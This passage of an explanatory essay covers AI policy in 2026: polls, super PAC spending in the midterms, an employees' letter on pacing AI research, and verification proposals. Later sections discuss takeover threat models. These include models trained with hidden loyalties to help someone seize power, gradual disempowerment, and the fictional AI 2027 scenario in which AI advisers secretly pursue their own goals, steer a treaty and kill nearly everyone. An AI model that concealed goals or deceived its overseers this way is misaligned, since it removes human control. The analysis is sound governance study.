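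Quinnipiac's 86% is the most relevant figure for a common minimum, and it is very high. However, it doesn't show whether people would accept higher prices or a smaller lead over China, because the question mentioned slower development but neither of those. The Fox News result is also a problem for any treaty, because Republicans who want safety rules may not want to negotiate them with other countries.

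Voters may not treat the issue as urgent. In July, the centre-left think tank Third Way found that voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families (Whittaker, 2026, *Proceed with Caution*). AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Neither party has yet convinced voters that it has the right approach, and Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center sees "real potential rewards" for whichever one does.

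Campaigners have organized both for and against restrictions on AI. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories want the ban to stay until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in", which would make public consent part of the terms. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia led a letter defending open-weight models. Willison noted that Anthropic hadn't signed it, though the company replied that it had never asked for a ban on such models.

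### Money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums, fought over AI rules in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

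More than a quarter of that was spent on one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. In November, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters opposed AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

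These results suggest that money can't easily buy public approval of AI. They are weaker evidence that voters punished opponents of regulation, because most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. The networks also avoided most close races, so their wins in safe seats mean little. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

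AI companies and their investors financed much of both campaigns, which is more worrying for public control. Brockman helped pay for the campaign for light regulation in the same year that he proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. These positions are consistent if he wants one national limit and no state ones. But candidates will notice that a single vote on AI can bring millions of dollars into their race.

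### State capacity

Voters can demand a slowdown, but no government currently has the tools to organize one that others could verify. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies made this point on 28 July in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask made a rough estimate that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures.

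They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

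Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement about it by praising better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger but thought fewer people would have signed a stronger one. Both are probably right. The vague wording that attracted so many signatories also lets them disagree later about when to use the tools.

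The Institute for Progress wants officials to decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, and to set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power into safety research, defences or wider use of existing AI. Under this scheme, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The institute expects that without a plan, a frightened public would push politicians into cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

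Its proposals include giving CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year and placing its staff inside AI companies. It also proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, which barely 50 people work on worldwide. In one proposed contest, teams would receive small computing clusters, make mock agreements about their use, and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. If this technology doesn't mature, governments might be able to enforce a limit only through large-scale inspections or by shutting down data centres, in which case pacing AI development would amount to pausing it.

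A simple calculation illustrates the case for building the tools for a slowdown before deciding whether to use them. Suppose the tools cost $1 billion, and there is a 10% chance that the world will need a slowdown worth $100 billion. The expected benefit of building them is then $10 billion, ten times the cost. Waiting would save the $1 billion most of the time, but the tools might take years to develop and arrive too late. However, a 9% chance that someone misuses the tools and does $100 billion of harm would cancel the entire $9 billion net gain. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the institute's report, say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, and they want to avoid creating any regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

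Opponents of new rules can also object that governments tend to use the powers they have, so they will soon exercise the option. Supporters of a stop have the opposite concern, that politicians will fund prizes and test centres and call the problem solved. Deciding where to put the expertise is a more practical difficulty. The institute would keep CAISI in the Commerce Department because of its technical staff, but that department also promotes American exports. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting and regulating nuclear power, until Congress split it up in 1974 after years of complaints that promotion came first.

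### A small group with a very large staff

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI acting on its own. One such harm would be a seizure of power. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought described three ways AI could help someone seize power. AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Someone could secretly train a model to serve them, and its hidden loyalty might pass to later models it helped build. Or a few people could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade on a scale nobody else could match.

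The last of these depends on the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. The Institute for Progress expects automated research to widen that gap, though it calls the resulting risks speculative. A pacing agreement could also widen the gap if it delayed releases but not internal use.

A coup might not be so easy. Several companies have models of similar ability, so a plotter in one of them would face opponents with AI of their own. Armies are slow to hand over control of their weapons, and a well-trained model might also refuse to take part. These protections could fail, because a burst of self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and a model refuses only if its developer has trained it to. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to make companies publish their rules for how their models should behave. Outsiders could then see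 whom a model is supposed to obey, though they would still need tests for hidden loyalties.

### Losing influence step by step

People could also lose control without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Krueger, David Duvenaud and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, and companies need workers and customers. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, they would need people less. More than 80% of US federal revenue now comes from taxes on personal income and payrolls. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have more reason to please those companies.

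Officials could gradually lose control of safety standards through steps that might each be sensible. For example, a regulator with too few staff might let an AI system summarize developers' safety reports, then recommend decisions, then draft the next version of the rules. Officials would still sign everything, but after a few years none of them could do the work without the AI system or explain why a threshold is where it is. Even people who saw the problem could struggle to reverse it, because a country that refused to delegate might fall behind one that did.

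People can have political power without having jobs. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments protect their pensions. However, they depend on institutions that other citizens still staff and finance. Oil states are a closer comparison, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing their people much. Political scientists have found that such governments tend to be less democratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may be enough to preserve democracy if they are in place first.

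AI could also help ordinary people, for example by explaining a 500-page bill or checking a minister's figures. That would strengthen voters as long as their AI advisers were about as good as those of governments and companies. Nobody has measured well whether people are gaining or losing influence overall, and the argument that they are gradually losing it rests mostly on reasoning and historical comparisons.

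### A treaty that serves its AI advisers

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes people giving up control through an agreement that looks like a success. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each rely on an AI system that secretly has its own goals. The two systems help negotiate a peace treaty and suggest that both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, which will enforce the terms. Each government believes the successor will protect it from the other, but it serves a compromise between the old systems' goals and later kills nearly everyone.

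The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that AI systems would do this. It illustrates how an agreement could have signatures, inspections and public support and still not be under human control, if the people involved couldn't understand or check what they had accepted. This worry applies directly to the Institute for Progress's idea of an AI inspector. The inspector would examine a rival's secret data, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then erase its own memory. Both sides would have to establish that the inspector was honest, preferably with methods people could follow without help from another AI system.

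### The fear of the enforcer

Some people fear a body strong enough to stop AI development anywhere more than they fear the dangers it would be meant to prevent. Whoever controlled such a body could favour allies, silence critics or keep the best models for themselves. Even some signatories of the employees' letter share part of this concern. One OpenAI employee promised to fight any permanent pause and any "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates".

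Governments have already given some grounds for concern that powers to oversee AI could be abused. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and it forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another, with few published rules. The officials may have had good security reasons, but outsiders couldn't tell. International inspections can be abused too. In 1999, American officials admitted that US spies had worked under cover on the United Nations teams inspecting Iraq's weapons.

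Supporters of enforcement answer that power will be concentrated either way, because if nobody can restrain the leading developers, their executives will make the same decisions with less accountability. Legislators can also divide the power to enforce, for example by letting one body test models, another order a halt, and a court review the order within days. They can make emergency powers expire unless elected representatives renew them. Each safeguard slows enforcement somewhat, which is a problem if the danger is a model that improves within weeks.

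The power needed to enforce an agreement depends a lot on what it covers. To check that developers test their models, inspectors need access to perhaps a dozen companies. To enforce the MIRI draft's limits on research, governments would have to track thousands of scientists and nearly every large group of advanced chips. Someone who fears both uncontrolled AI and an uncontrolled enforcer therefore has a reason to prefer the narrower agreement, unless they think it would leave the worst dangers in place.
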